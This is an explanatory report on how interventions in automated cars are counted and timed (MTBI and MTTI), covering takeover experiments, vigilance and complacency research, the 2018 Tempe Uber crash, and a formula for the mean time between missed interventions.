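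An annual total also counts every disengagement equally, whether the software shuts down just before a crash or a driver calmly takes over at an empty junction. In October 2021, a Pony AI test car hit a road divider and a street sign. According to an account of the federal investigation quoted in the committee's paper, small rounding errors had led the software to conclude wrongly that the car's position did not match its map. The driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds.

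For driver assistance in ordinary cars, the best-known recent figure comes from AAA, the US motoring organisation, which tested such systems in traffic in 2025 and reported a notable event every nine minutes. This is an MTBI only if the driver had to act in every event, and a car can make a noticeable mistake and then correct it without the driver's help. The MTBI would be ten minutes if drivers had to act in nine events out of ten, and 18 minutes if they had to act in half.

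Either way, the cars needed help far more often than the California figures suggest for Waymo or Zoox. That is unsurprising, since the makers of Level 2 systems can leave difficult situations to the driver, which the developer of a driverless taxi ultimately cannot do.

### Why the figures do not form one ranking

The averages range from 106 seconds for the San Diego mail vehicle to about 3,000 hours for Zoox, a ratio of roughly 100,000 to one. Better technology must explain some of that gap, but the San Diego log included every switch-off on a busy campus, while Zoox drove on public roads and reported only the events it judged to meet a legal definition.

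A made-up day of testing shows how much the counting rule matters by itself. A car drives itself for ten hours, during which five things happen:

| Event | On/off log | California's old rule | California's new failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the driver takes over | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The car follows the wrong lines at roadworks and the driver steers away | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
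| The driver takes over before a narrow gap, as a precaution | Yes | Unclear | No |
| The driver switches off the automation at the depot | Yes | No | No |
| The car brakes hard for a shadow, then carries on | No | No | No |
| **Resulting MTBI** | **2.5 h** | **3.3 or 5 h** | **5 or 10 h** |

Three of the five events are interventions, so the MTBI is 3.3 hours. The raw log gives a shorter MTBI because it also includes the depot event. The new California rule gives a longer one because it excludes the precautionary intervention and perhaps the roadworks intervention. A count of notable events might include the braking event, which none of the three columns includes.

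So the same car on the same day can have an MTBI of 2.5 or 10 hours, even with the same roads, weather and driver. Correcting the published averages would require the full list of events, including those companies decided not to report.

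## How is MTTI measured, and how long do people take?

California's disengagement reports counted takeovers, but only some companies recorded how long each one took. Most of the evidence on MTTI therefore comes from experiments, in which researchers put a volunteer in an automated car or a simulator, trigger a takeover request and time the response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an earlier analysis that found an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

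### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is watching a film in a Level 3 car on a motorway when a chime sounds, because a broken-down van is blocking the lane ahead. She has to notice the chime, look at the road, put her hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal, work out what is happening, decide whether to brake or change lanes, act, and then steady the car. These steps overlap. She can reach for the wheel while looking up, and she may start braking before deciding whether to steer as well.

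Gold and colleagues timed several of the steps in a 2013 simulator experiment. The drivers were travelling at 120 km/h towards a stationary object, and the request to take over came either five or seven seconds before the car would have hit it. The table below shows averages from that experiment, as reported by Lu (2020) in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* and by Liang and colleagues, except for the last row, which Lu takes from other simulator research.

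| Step | What the researchers timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 s after the request |
| Getting ready | Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s after the request |
| Acting | First deliberate steering or braking | 2.1 s (5 s budget) or 2.9 s (7 s budget) after the request |
| Checking the surroundings | First look at a mirror | About 3 s after the request |
| Steadying the car | Control fully stable again | Up to 20 or 40 s after taking over |

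The table has no row for deciding because nobody can observe a decision directly. Researchers usually infer it from the first deliberate action. The order of the rows is a bit worrying because drivers with a five-second budget acted, on average, almost a second before the typical mirror check. This suggests that many of them started to brake or steer without knowing what was beside or behind them.

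### Where the clock starts and stops

The international standard ISO 21959 ends takeover time at "the start of manual driving". According to Liang and colleagues, researchers interpret this phrase in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands on the wheel, and others when the driver makes the first conscious control input. In Gold's experiment, the first interpretation would give 1.5 seconds and the second 2.1 or 2.9 seconds.

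Liang and colleagues prefer the second reading, partly because physical readiness is largely a reflex and takes about as long in easy situations as in difficult ones. A carmaker that timed only how quickly drivers put their hands on the wheel could wrongly conclude that heavy traffic doesn't affect them.

Even researchers who time the first conscious input don't agree on what it is. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, by Cao, Zhou and colleagues, reviewed 71 papers published up to January 2020. Thirty of them measured the time until the driver switched off the automation, 25 until the first manoeuvre, and 14 until a hand or foot reached the controls (some papers used more than one measure). The most common definition of a first manoeuvre was turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down,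 but the steering threshold ranged from 0.25 degrees in one experiment to 10 degrees in another.

The steering threshold's effect on measured takeover time depends on how fast the driver turns the wheel. At a gentle 5 degrees per second, the wheel passes 0.25 degrees in 0.05 seconds but takes two seconds to reach 10 degrees. In a swerve at 100 degrees per second, it passes both thresholds within about a tenth of a second. High thresholds therefore mostly inflate the times of calm takeovers, but very low ones can count a hand brushing the wheel as a takeover.

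When the clock starts can matter just as much. Suppose the car from the roadworks drive had detected its mistake and sounded an alarm 1.5 seconds after it began to drift. If the driver steered away 2.5 seconds later, her takeover time would be 2.5 seconds, but four seconds would have passed since the error. Timing only from the request could also make a bad design look better. People tend to respond faster when danger is obvious, so a carmaker that delayed its requests might record shorter takeover times while leaving drivers less room to avoid a crash. If the researchers know when the error began, it's worth reporting both intervals.

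### Results with a takeover request

The longest times in the best-known experiments come from situations with no urgency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control when prompted, with no time pressure, as they might before a planned motorway exit. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper. Those who only monitored it took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, the range reported by the University of Southampton. The newspaper readers were slower and more variable.

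One driver with nothing else to do took 25.7 seconds to take over. A range depends only on the fastest and slowest takeovers, so a single unhurried driver can widen it. We can't tell from the figure whether that driver needed the time or chose to use it. Eriksson and Stanton found that transitions without time pressure took substantially longer than the urgent ones in earlier research, so at least some of the delay was probably a choice.

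In urgent situations the averages are much closer together. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Older drivers did about as well as younger ones in that experiment. In another experiment, where the situation was less urgent and everyone had been reading, the older group took 4.33 seconds and the younger group 3.61. The evidence on age is mixed, and two experiments with different tasks aren't enough to determine its effect.

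Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time, although the effect is modest. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, included in Liang and colleagues' review, the average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. But in an experiment by Clark and Feng, the average fell slightly when the budget rose from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds. A takeover time measured with one budget therefore doesn't necessarily hold for another.

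#### Getting the driver's attention

Studies agree more about the type of alert. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) reports the NHTSA experiments, which used prototype vehicles on test tracks instead of a simulator. The first of the three experiments tested takeover requests at Level 2. The researchers timed the reaction to the alert separately from the return to manual control, which helps show whether a slow driver missed the alert or noticed it and then hesitated. They concluded that the most effective ways of handing over control did not rely on a visual signal alone.

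Adding sound or vibration to a visual request probably helps most with drivers who would otherwise miss the request. In a simulator study reported in the Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* (2019), all 40 drivers received both a sound and a visual warning when the automation failed, and half later reported that they had not seen the visual one. The benefit is probably modest for drivers who do notice the visual request. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request alone and 1.88 seconds when the researchers added vibration.

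### How long it takes to understand the traffic

Steering and pedal sensors can show when a driver acts, but not whether she knows what is around her. Lu tried to measure this awareness with animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car travelling at about 100 km/h in the middle lane. Thirty-four people each watched 24 clips, which lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip they placed the other cars on an overhead view of the road and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own car.

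People made fewer mistakes about the number and position of the cars after watching longer clips, but this improvement levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Speed matters when changing lanes, because a car 40 metres behind in the next lane is harmless if it is keeping pace, but will be alongside in four seconds if it is closing at 10 metres per second.

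In a second experiment, Lu asked 32 people to choose at the end of each clip whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or leave the automation in charge. Some clips ended with the car ahead slowing to a standstill. After watching for nine seconds, participants chose correctly in only 75 per cent of these dangerous scenes. In the one-second clips, the danger ahead made them less likely to look at the rear-view mirror, and they remembered the surrounding traffic less well.

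These results suggest that someone who swerves three seconds after a request usually has an incomplete picture of the traffic, but they don't give a minimum takeover time. Participants watched attentively from the first frame, so their viewing times leave out the delay of noticing a request and putting down a phone. On the other hand, a driver can brake for one car without remembering the positions of six. All 34 people in the first experiment were also between 20 and 31 years old.

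Lu cites a similar result from Samuel and colleagues, who found that drivers needed at least eight seconds after automated driving ended to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when driving manually.

### Reactions to silent failures

When the automation makes a mistake without warning, researchers need to know exactly when the mistake began, which they can ensure by scripting it in a simulator. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers wear virtual-reality headsets and overtake slower traffic on a two-lane road. Speed was fixed at 50 km/h, so the drivers could only steer. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had failed to detect him.

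George and colleagues compared two ways of sharing the wheel. Under "haptic shared control", the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, with the driver correcting the automation as it steers. Under "traded control", the automation steers alone until the driver pushes hard enough, and then the driver has full control. They measured the time from when the automation's steering force began to change sharply to the driver's first detectable response.

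Drivers reacted faster under shared control by 1.33 standard deviations, which is a large difference but doesn't by itself give an MTTI in seconds. They also kept a somewhat larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. A likely reason is that they were already helping to steer, so they could feel the car begin to turn.

However, part of the difference in reaction time could come from how it was measured. Under shared control, timing stopped when the driver's force opposed the automation's, while under traded control it stopped when the driver gained authority over the steering. These events may happen at different points in a driver's response. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because the group was small and consisted of people aged 23 to 36 from one university.

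The drivers' own ratings were a poor guide to how fast they had reacted. Those who reacted later tended to report more control over the car. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. In the Mineta study, more than three-quarters of drivers steered and accelerated after the automation failed, and a third of those wrongly believed afterwards that they had braked. Researchers therefore have to measure MTTI from recordings of the controls and the road rather than from drivers' own accounts.

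### Why the mean is a poor summary

Suppose ten drivers take over after 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 17 seconds. The mean is 5 seconds, and the median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is 3.5 seconds. If the car gives them a time budget of 6 seconds, the mean and median are both within it, but two of the ten drivers take over too late.

The mean can also improve without reducing the number of late drivers. If a new alert made the eight fastest drivers one second quicker, the mean would fall to 4.2 seconds, but two drivers would still be late. If the alert only cut the seven-second takeover to five seconds, the mean would fall less, to 4.8 seconds, but only one driver would be late.

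Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most drivers bunched together and a long tail of slow ones. This tail can matter even when the mean and standard deviation look reassuring. The older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. With those values, about 1 takeover in 1,000 would last more than ten seconds if the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, compared with about 12 in 1,000 if they followed a right-skewed lognormal curve.

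*Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation* (Dinparastdjadid, 2020) looked at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of takeover time as well as the mean. The data came from a simulator experiment that varied the time budget, the visual demand of the drivers' other task and the type of event. These conditions affected fast, typical and slow takeovers by different amounts, so a single figure for each condition's effect on takeover time would have been misleading.

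#### Missing takeovers and small samples

Averages can also leave out the worst cases. If the ten drivers above were heading for an obstacle six seconds away, the last two would crash before they acted. An experiment that ended at the crash and reported only completed takeovers would average the other eight times and get 3.25 seconds, which is shorter than the mean for all ten. A driver who never responds has no takeover time to include. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the share of drivers who acted in time, with nonresponders counted as late.

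Small experiments estimate that share poorly. If two out of ten drivers are late, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. If none of 40 drivers are late, the true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of takeovers are late, researchers would need about 300 takeovers in a row with none late, preferably each by a different person. Most of the experiments here involved a few dozen people.

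### Do people in experiments expect something to happen?

George and colleagues warned their drivers that the automation might cause a collision, and staged a failure in every automated run. A run lasted about 103 seconds, so each driver faced eight failures in under 14 minutes of automated driving. The San Diego mail vehicle needed help at roughly the same rate, but an ordinary driver might go for weeks without a failure. Drivers who expect a failure will probably watch for it, so such experiments may underestimate how long ordinary drivers take to intervene.

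Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, note that researchers use simulators to reproduce risky situations that they could not test in reality. That is a good reason to use a simulator, but it doesn't make the resulting times accurate for real roads.

A more convincing argument is that the comparisons still hold. If two groups are equally suspicious and one gets a better alert, the difference between them is probably due to the alert. Such comparisons can show which design is better, though not necessarily by how much. An alert that saves half a second for someone half-expecting it might save far more for someone absorbed in a film.

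Takeover times in experiments could be shorter or longer than in real driving. Volunteers expect to take over, which probably makes them faster. If attentive volunteers choose the wrong action in a quarter of dangerous scenes after nine seconds, distracted drivers are unlikely to do better. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so some volunteers may respond less urgently than they would in traffic. It's not clear that these effects cancel, so the experimental times may not be a lower limit on real ones.

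Data from real cars only partly answer the objection. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with company averages of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds and an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the wider literature. However, like the 0.85-second average in California's earlier reports, these times presumably come from safety drivers, so they are weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary driver reading a newspaper would take over. The NHTSA track experiments come closer to answering the objection, since they used real cars, but those participants also knew that they were in a study.

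The objection seems valid for absolute times but weaker for comparisons between designs. Analysing each person's first, unannounced event separately partly addresses it, but leaves a much smaller sample. The 24 drivers in the steering experiment experienced 192 failures, of which only 24 were a driver's first. Even a first event comes within an hour or so of signing a consent form, so it can't reproduce the loss of attention that may develop over months of uneventful driving.

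### Why a fast takeover can still be a bad one

Drivers in Gold's experiment took over 0.8 seconds sooner when the request came five seconds before the obstacle instead of seven, but they had only 2.9 seconds left when they acted, instead of 4.1. At 120 km/h, a driver who only braked would then have needed a deceleration of at least 5.7 metres per second squared to stop in time, about 40 per cent more than the 4.1 metres per second squared needed with the seven-second warning. In the experiment, drivers did brake and steer more abruptly when they had less warning.

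Dinparastdjadid explains this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In her model, a driver gathers evidence about the situation until it reaches a threshold, and then acts. The threshold falls as the deadline approaches, so the driver decides faster but is more likely to take the wrong action because of a misleading first impression. A slow takeover therefore isn't always a sign of inattention, since the driver may be using the time to check a mirror.

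Researchers judge how well a takeover went by what the car did next. Cao and colleagues sort the measures into five groups: the margin to a collision, speed and acceleration, position in the lane, steering, and braking. The most common measure of margin is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if neither changed speed, and the minimum is its lowest value during the takeover. For lane position, researchers most often use the standard deviation, which is large if the car weaves. Dinparastdjadid also counted "chain corrections", the repeated swings of the wheel after a driver steers too far and has to steer back.

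These measures aren't always consistent with takeover time or with each other. In the Mineta study, drivers aged 55 and over drifted least from the centre of the lane, though older drivers are often assumed to be worse at takeovers. All age groups did better at 55 mph than at 65. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out and no accepted standard, so two research teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of takeover.

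Ending MTTI at the first *effective* action solves only part of this problem. Two drivers might each be seven seconds from the broken-down van at 120 km/h. One swerves around it after 1.8 seconds and forces a car in the next lane to brake hard. The other checks the mirror, brakes after 3.2 seconds and stops 20 metres short. Both avoid the van, so the first driver has the better time to intervene, and only a record of the surrounding traffic would show that he nearly caused a different crash.

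## Do people respond worse when interventions are rare?

Suppose two people each supervise a Level 2 car on the motorway for an hour a day. One car has an MTBI of ten minutes, so its driver takes over about six times a day. The other has an MTBI of 100 hours, so its driver takes over once every 100 days on average. When the second car makes a mistake, its driver has had little practice, has no recent reason to expect trouble and may not be watching. If this makes drivers respond more slowly or miss more failures, MTTI or the share of missed interventions will rise as MTBI grows.

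People probably do respond worse when interventions are rare, but the size of the effect in cars is unclear. A driver's attention may fade because nothing happens, she may come to trust the car more than it deserves, her skill may decline, or she may pick up her phone. The cause matters because a camera can detect a driver who is looking at her phone but not one who is looking at the road and waiting for the car to brake.

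### The ironies of automation

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants where operators watch an automatic process and take over when it goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves operators to watch for rare problems and handle the cases the designers could not automate.

Bainbridge argued that this arrangement erodes the abilities it depends on. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may control the plant like a novice, overshooting the target and making the process swing around it instead of moving it there with a few smooth adjustments. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but a driver heading for a row of cones has only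 a few seconds.

Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training that person. This is close to a claim about MTBI.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment. Many faults in industrial plants develop slowly enough for an operator to think, but Bainbridge thought the response had to be automatic when a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning. If an automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Applied strictly to cars, this rule would prevent designers from relying on the driver to catch many silent failures at motorway speed.

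### Does attention fade with time or with rarity?

Bainbridge cited experiments Mackworth published in 1950 for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15 per cent during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. According to *Underload on the Road*, a review by McWilliams and Ward (2021), partial automation on highways can have a similar effect because it leaves drivers with too little to do. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that a driver's mind can also wander without her choosing to do anything else.

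Canellas and Haga (2020) use this kind of research in *Unsafe At Any Level* to argue that Level 2 gives drivers a job that people cannot do for long. The article is an opinion piece with no new data, but its argument is a reasonable objection to long periods of supervision. It is less clear that the argument supports the claim about MTBI, because half an hour is short compared with the MTBI of a good system.

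If interventions come at random, a driver whose car has an MTBI of ten minutes has a 5 per cent chance of going half an hour without one. The chance is 61 per cent at an MTBI of one hour, 95 per cent at ten hours and 99.5 per cent at 100 hours. So if attention falls for half an hour and then levels off, most of the loss will already have occurred by the time MTBI reaches a few hours. Raising MTBI from ten hours to 100 would cause little further loss of this kind.

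The claim about MTBI therefore needs evidence that rarity itself worsens people's responses, apart from the effect of time spent watching. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists a low rate of critical events as a separate cause of falling vigilance. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report on a fatal crash in Arizona, cites Davies and Parasuraman (1982) for the finding that people are worse at detecting automation failures when they are rare.

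That finding is the most direct support for the claim, but it predates self-driving cars and doesn't measure how many seconds slower a driver responds when MTBI doubles. Drivers supervising a car also have more to look at than people doing a typical monitoring task, although they can look at the scenery without checking what the car is doing.

In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers did, and came closer to a collision. This suggests that people are slower to respond when supervising a car than when driving it, but experiments that compare automated with manual driving don't show whether people become slower still as the automation's failures become rarer.

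### Watching the road without expecting to act

Fading attention cannot be the whole explanation, because some drivers crash while looking at the obstacle. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car, which then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. In the two experiments for which crash figures are available, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object with their eyes on it.

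Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. The drivers also knew that the automation had limits, because all 76 had received instructions about them and 60 had received detailed classroom training.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the recordings of those 76 drivers, made on a test track near Gothenburg. A human driver hidden in the back seat simulated the automation, so the researchers could make it look almost perfect. The test car followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead car, and reappeared about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

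After the drive, Pipkorn and colleagues asked the drivers how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 who reported low trust crashed, nor did any of the four in between.

The two main groups showed surprise at about the same time, more than seven seconds before reaching the object, but the high-trust drivers steered later. The median high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the median low-trust driver. Measured from when the lead car began to move aside, the delays were about 2.4 seconds for the high-trust group and 1.6 seconds for the low-trust group. Nearly half of the drivers who crashed never steered. The medians include these drivers because the researchers set their steering time to the moment of impact.

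High-trust drivers appear to have seen the object and waited for the car to deal with it. Almost all those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. However, people who have just hit a balloon car may say they trusted the automation in order to explain the crash. For this reason, Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association. Inattention may also have contributed, since 70 per cent of those who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the preceding half hour.

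Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not steer significantly earlier than the others, and 9 of 30 crashed, compared with 12 of 46 without the rule. The crash rate was also almost the same for both objects, with 8 of 30 drivers hitting the car and 13 of 46 hitting the bag, so it seems unlikely that drivers crashed mainly because they judged the bag harmless.

After the car had worked well for only 30 minutes, many drivers were unready for the first situation it didn't handle. Every driver had the same uneventful half hour, so the experiment cannot show whether earlier failures would have prevented some of the crashes.

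### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated testing hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's rules required the safety driver to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot above the brake. According to the NTSB, the driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone.

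| Time before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian but classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Software recognises an emergency, then holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
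| About 1 s | Gives no alert | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 s | Automation switches off | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. With that braking off, the car depended heavily on the safety driver.

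The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The safety driver reacted quickly after looking up, turning the wheel about one second later. That was about 5.6 seconds after the radar first detected the pedestrian, but the car was still coming out of a curve at first detection, so even an attentive driver might not have seen the pedestrian yet.

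The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times under automation, which gave her many chances to become complacent. But she put the phone in place before the drive began, and people also use phones while driving ordinary cars. The crash alone cannot show whether she would have left the phone in her bag if the car had failed more often.

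Interventions were not especially rare that night, either. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the automation was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. The alert worked with the same driver and the same phone in the car. But dangerous failures that she had to notice for herself may have been rare. An MTBI that combines both kinds of event can be short even when failures like these are far apart, so companies should calculate a separate MTBI for interventions without an alert.

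### Why the link is hard to measure

A direct test would give several groups of drivers the same car and the same final surprise, but vary the number of failures beforehand. It would need many drivers because each can be surprised only once. If 28 per cent crashed after an uneventful drive and 14 per cent after a drive with frequent failures, researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

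Data from ordinary roads would avoid the artificial setting but make slow responses harder to explain. As engineers fix the common faults, the remaining ones are likely to be stranger. Drivers of a car with a long MTBI might be slow because their few interventions are difficult, rather than because they have become worse supervisors. Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial plants, where automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

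The effect probably also depends on whether the car warns the driver to take over. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, calls silent failure, where the car gives no warning, the worst case. It concludes that takeover requests improve responses, partly because they make drivers look at the road ahead and the mirrors. Fading vigilance should therefore matter less at Level 3, where the driver doesn't have to notice the failure. Loss of skill would still matter, but it could take months or years, so half-hour experiments can't measure it.

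A car with a longer MTBI can still be safer overall, even if its supervisor responds worse. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) notes that the overall failure rate is the automation's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor misses. The overall rate therefore falls if the automation's failure rate falls faster than the share of missed failures rises.

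### Can monitoring, training or shorter shifts help?

Even when interventions are rare, companies can probably reduce supervisors' phone use and long glances away by monitoring them. In Gothenburg, reminders kept drivers looking at the road, but some drivers still crashed while they watched and waited. The monitoring was also unusually careful, because a researcher in the back seat followed each driver's eyes on video and triggered the reminders by hand.

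A hands-on-wheel rule may help with some types of failure but not others. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. This led to more successful interventions when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. A driver holding the wheel can feel it turn the wrong way, but gets no such clue when the car is driving straight towards an obstacle.

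Monitoring also requires someone to act on the results. *Adaptive automation* notes that drivers can ignore alerts. Companies can also ignore recordings. Uber had cameras facing its safety drivers before the Tempe crash, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. They caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Most checks took place only after someone had reported a possible violation, so we can't tell from that number how common phone use was.

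After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerts a driver who looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It also put a second person back in the car, a role it had removed about five months before the crash. The NTSB concluded that these changes began to address the problem, but it did not measure their effect. A fall in incidents would have been hard to attribute to the changes, because Uber restarted testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

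Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. That may reduce fatigue, but it would not have prevented the Tempe crash, which happened after about 45 minutes of driving. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. If attention fades within half an hour, a four-hour limit is much too long to prevent the lapse. Having two trained people swap seats every 30 minutes would fit the vigilance research better, although the swaps would interrupt testing and might not reduce misplaced trust.

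Training has a mixed record too. The Gothenburg drivers had learned about the automation's limits, and Uber's three-week course included motorised dummy pedestrians. But drivers can know that a car can fail without expecting it to fail at that moment. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Drivers can easily do the first by switching off the automation for part of a journey. This should preserve ordinary driving skill but won't give them practice at catching the car's mistakes.

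Deliberately adding failures would provide that practice. Bainbridge thought this would be a mistake in a working plant, because operators would stop trusting the system. In a car, somewhat less trust might help, because none of the low-trust drivers in Gothenburg crashed. But staging failures in traffic would be dangerous, so this should be done in a simulator or on a closed track.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Liu and He, 2026) tested augmented-reality displays that project information into the driver's view of the road. In a simulator study of 48 people, the displays improved takeovers after silent failures, apparently by making drivers more aware of the situation. The benefit might not last over months of use. Bainbridge warned that operators won't watch a monitoring display if the automation hardly ever fails, and drivers might ignore a windscreen display for the same reason.

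Victor and colleagues recommend that carmakers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must lead and share control. The shared steering that George and colleagues tested is one way to do the latter. Another is the backup automation described in *Adaptive automation*, in which the person drives and the car takes control only if she becomes distracted. She gets practice on every journey, but a very reliable backup could give her a new reason to stop paying attention.

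## How can the two metrics guide the design of a car?

A car that rarely needs its driver can be less safe than one that needs her often, if she is much more likely to respond too late. Designers can check for this by calculating the mean time between missed interventions:

$$\text{mean time between missed interventions} = \frac{M}{p}$$

Here $M$ is the average automated driving time between moments when the car needs an intervention, and $p$ is the probability that the driver does not respond effectively within the time budget.

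Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once every 10 hours, and 5 per cent of responses are too late. It has one missed intervention every 10 / 0.05 = 200 hours. New software then halves the needed interventions to one every 20 hours, but drivers pay less attention and 12 per cent of responses are too late. The car now has a missed intervention every 167 hours, so the update has made it less safe even though the driver has to intervene less often. The update would have made the car safer if the share of late responses had stayed below 10 per cent.

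The formula expresses the failure-rate calculation in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* as an average time. The method for calculating $p$ from response times and time budgets is inferred from the definitions of the two metrics.

### What the calculation assumes

MTTI does not appear in the formula because $p$ depends on how many responses are very slow, which may not be clear from an average. $M$ and $p$ must also describe the same events. If $p$ comes from an experiment with loud alarms, it does not measure responses to silent failures, so $M$ should not include them. A company can instead calculate the rate of missed interventions for each type of event and add the rates together.

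The share of late responses, $p$, can rise even when drivers are as attentive as before. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf point out in *Considering human/machine interactions* that safety drivers report the hazards they notice most easily and engineers then fix those, so the remaining hazards tend to be harder to notice. Suppose a car needs 100 interventions in 1,000 hours. Ninety are for obvious problems, of which drivers miss 2 per cent, and ten are for subtle ones, of which they miss 32 per cent. Drivers therefore miss five in total, so $p$ is 5 per cent. If engineers fix 50 of the obvious problems, drivers will miss four of the remaining 50. $p$ rises to 8 per cent, but the mean time between misses also rises, from 200 to 250 hours.

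Fixing faults cannot make the car less safe in this way. $p$ can reach 12 per cent only if drivers get worse at catching the remaining faults or the new software adds faults that are harder to catch. A company that sees $p$ rise should find out which happened before it blames its drivers.

The result also depends on where the time budget ends. Researchers typically consider a takeover safe if the takeover time is shorter than the time budget. Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2024), in *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions*, argue that this test can overlook dangerous takeovers, because a driver who has begun to brake still needs time to slow down. They propose comparing two periods that end later. "Time to control" ends when the driver no longer has to brake to avoid a collision, and the "safe time budget" ends just before the collision. In their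 traffic simulations, this comparison identified crashes that the usual test would have missed.

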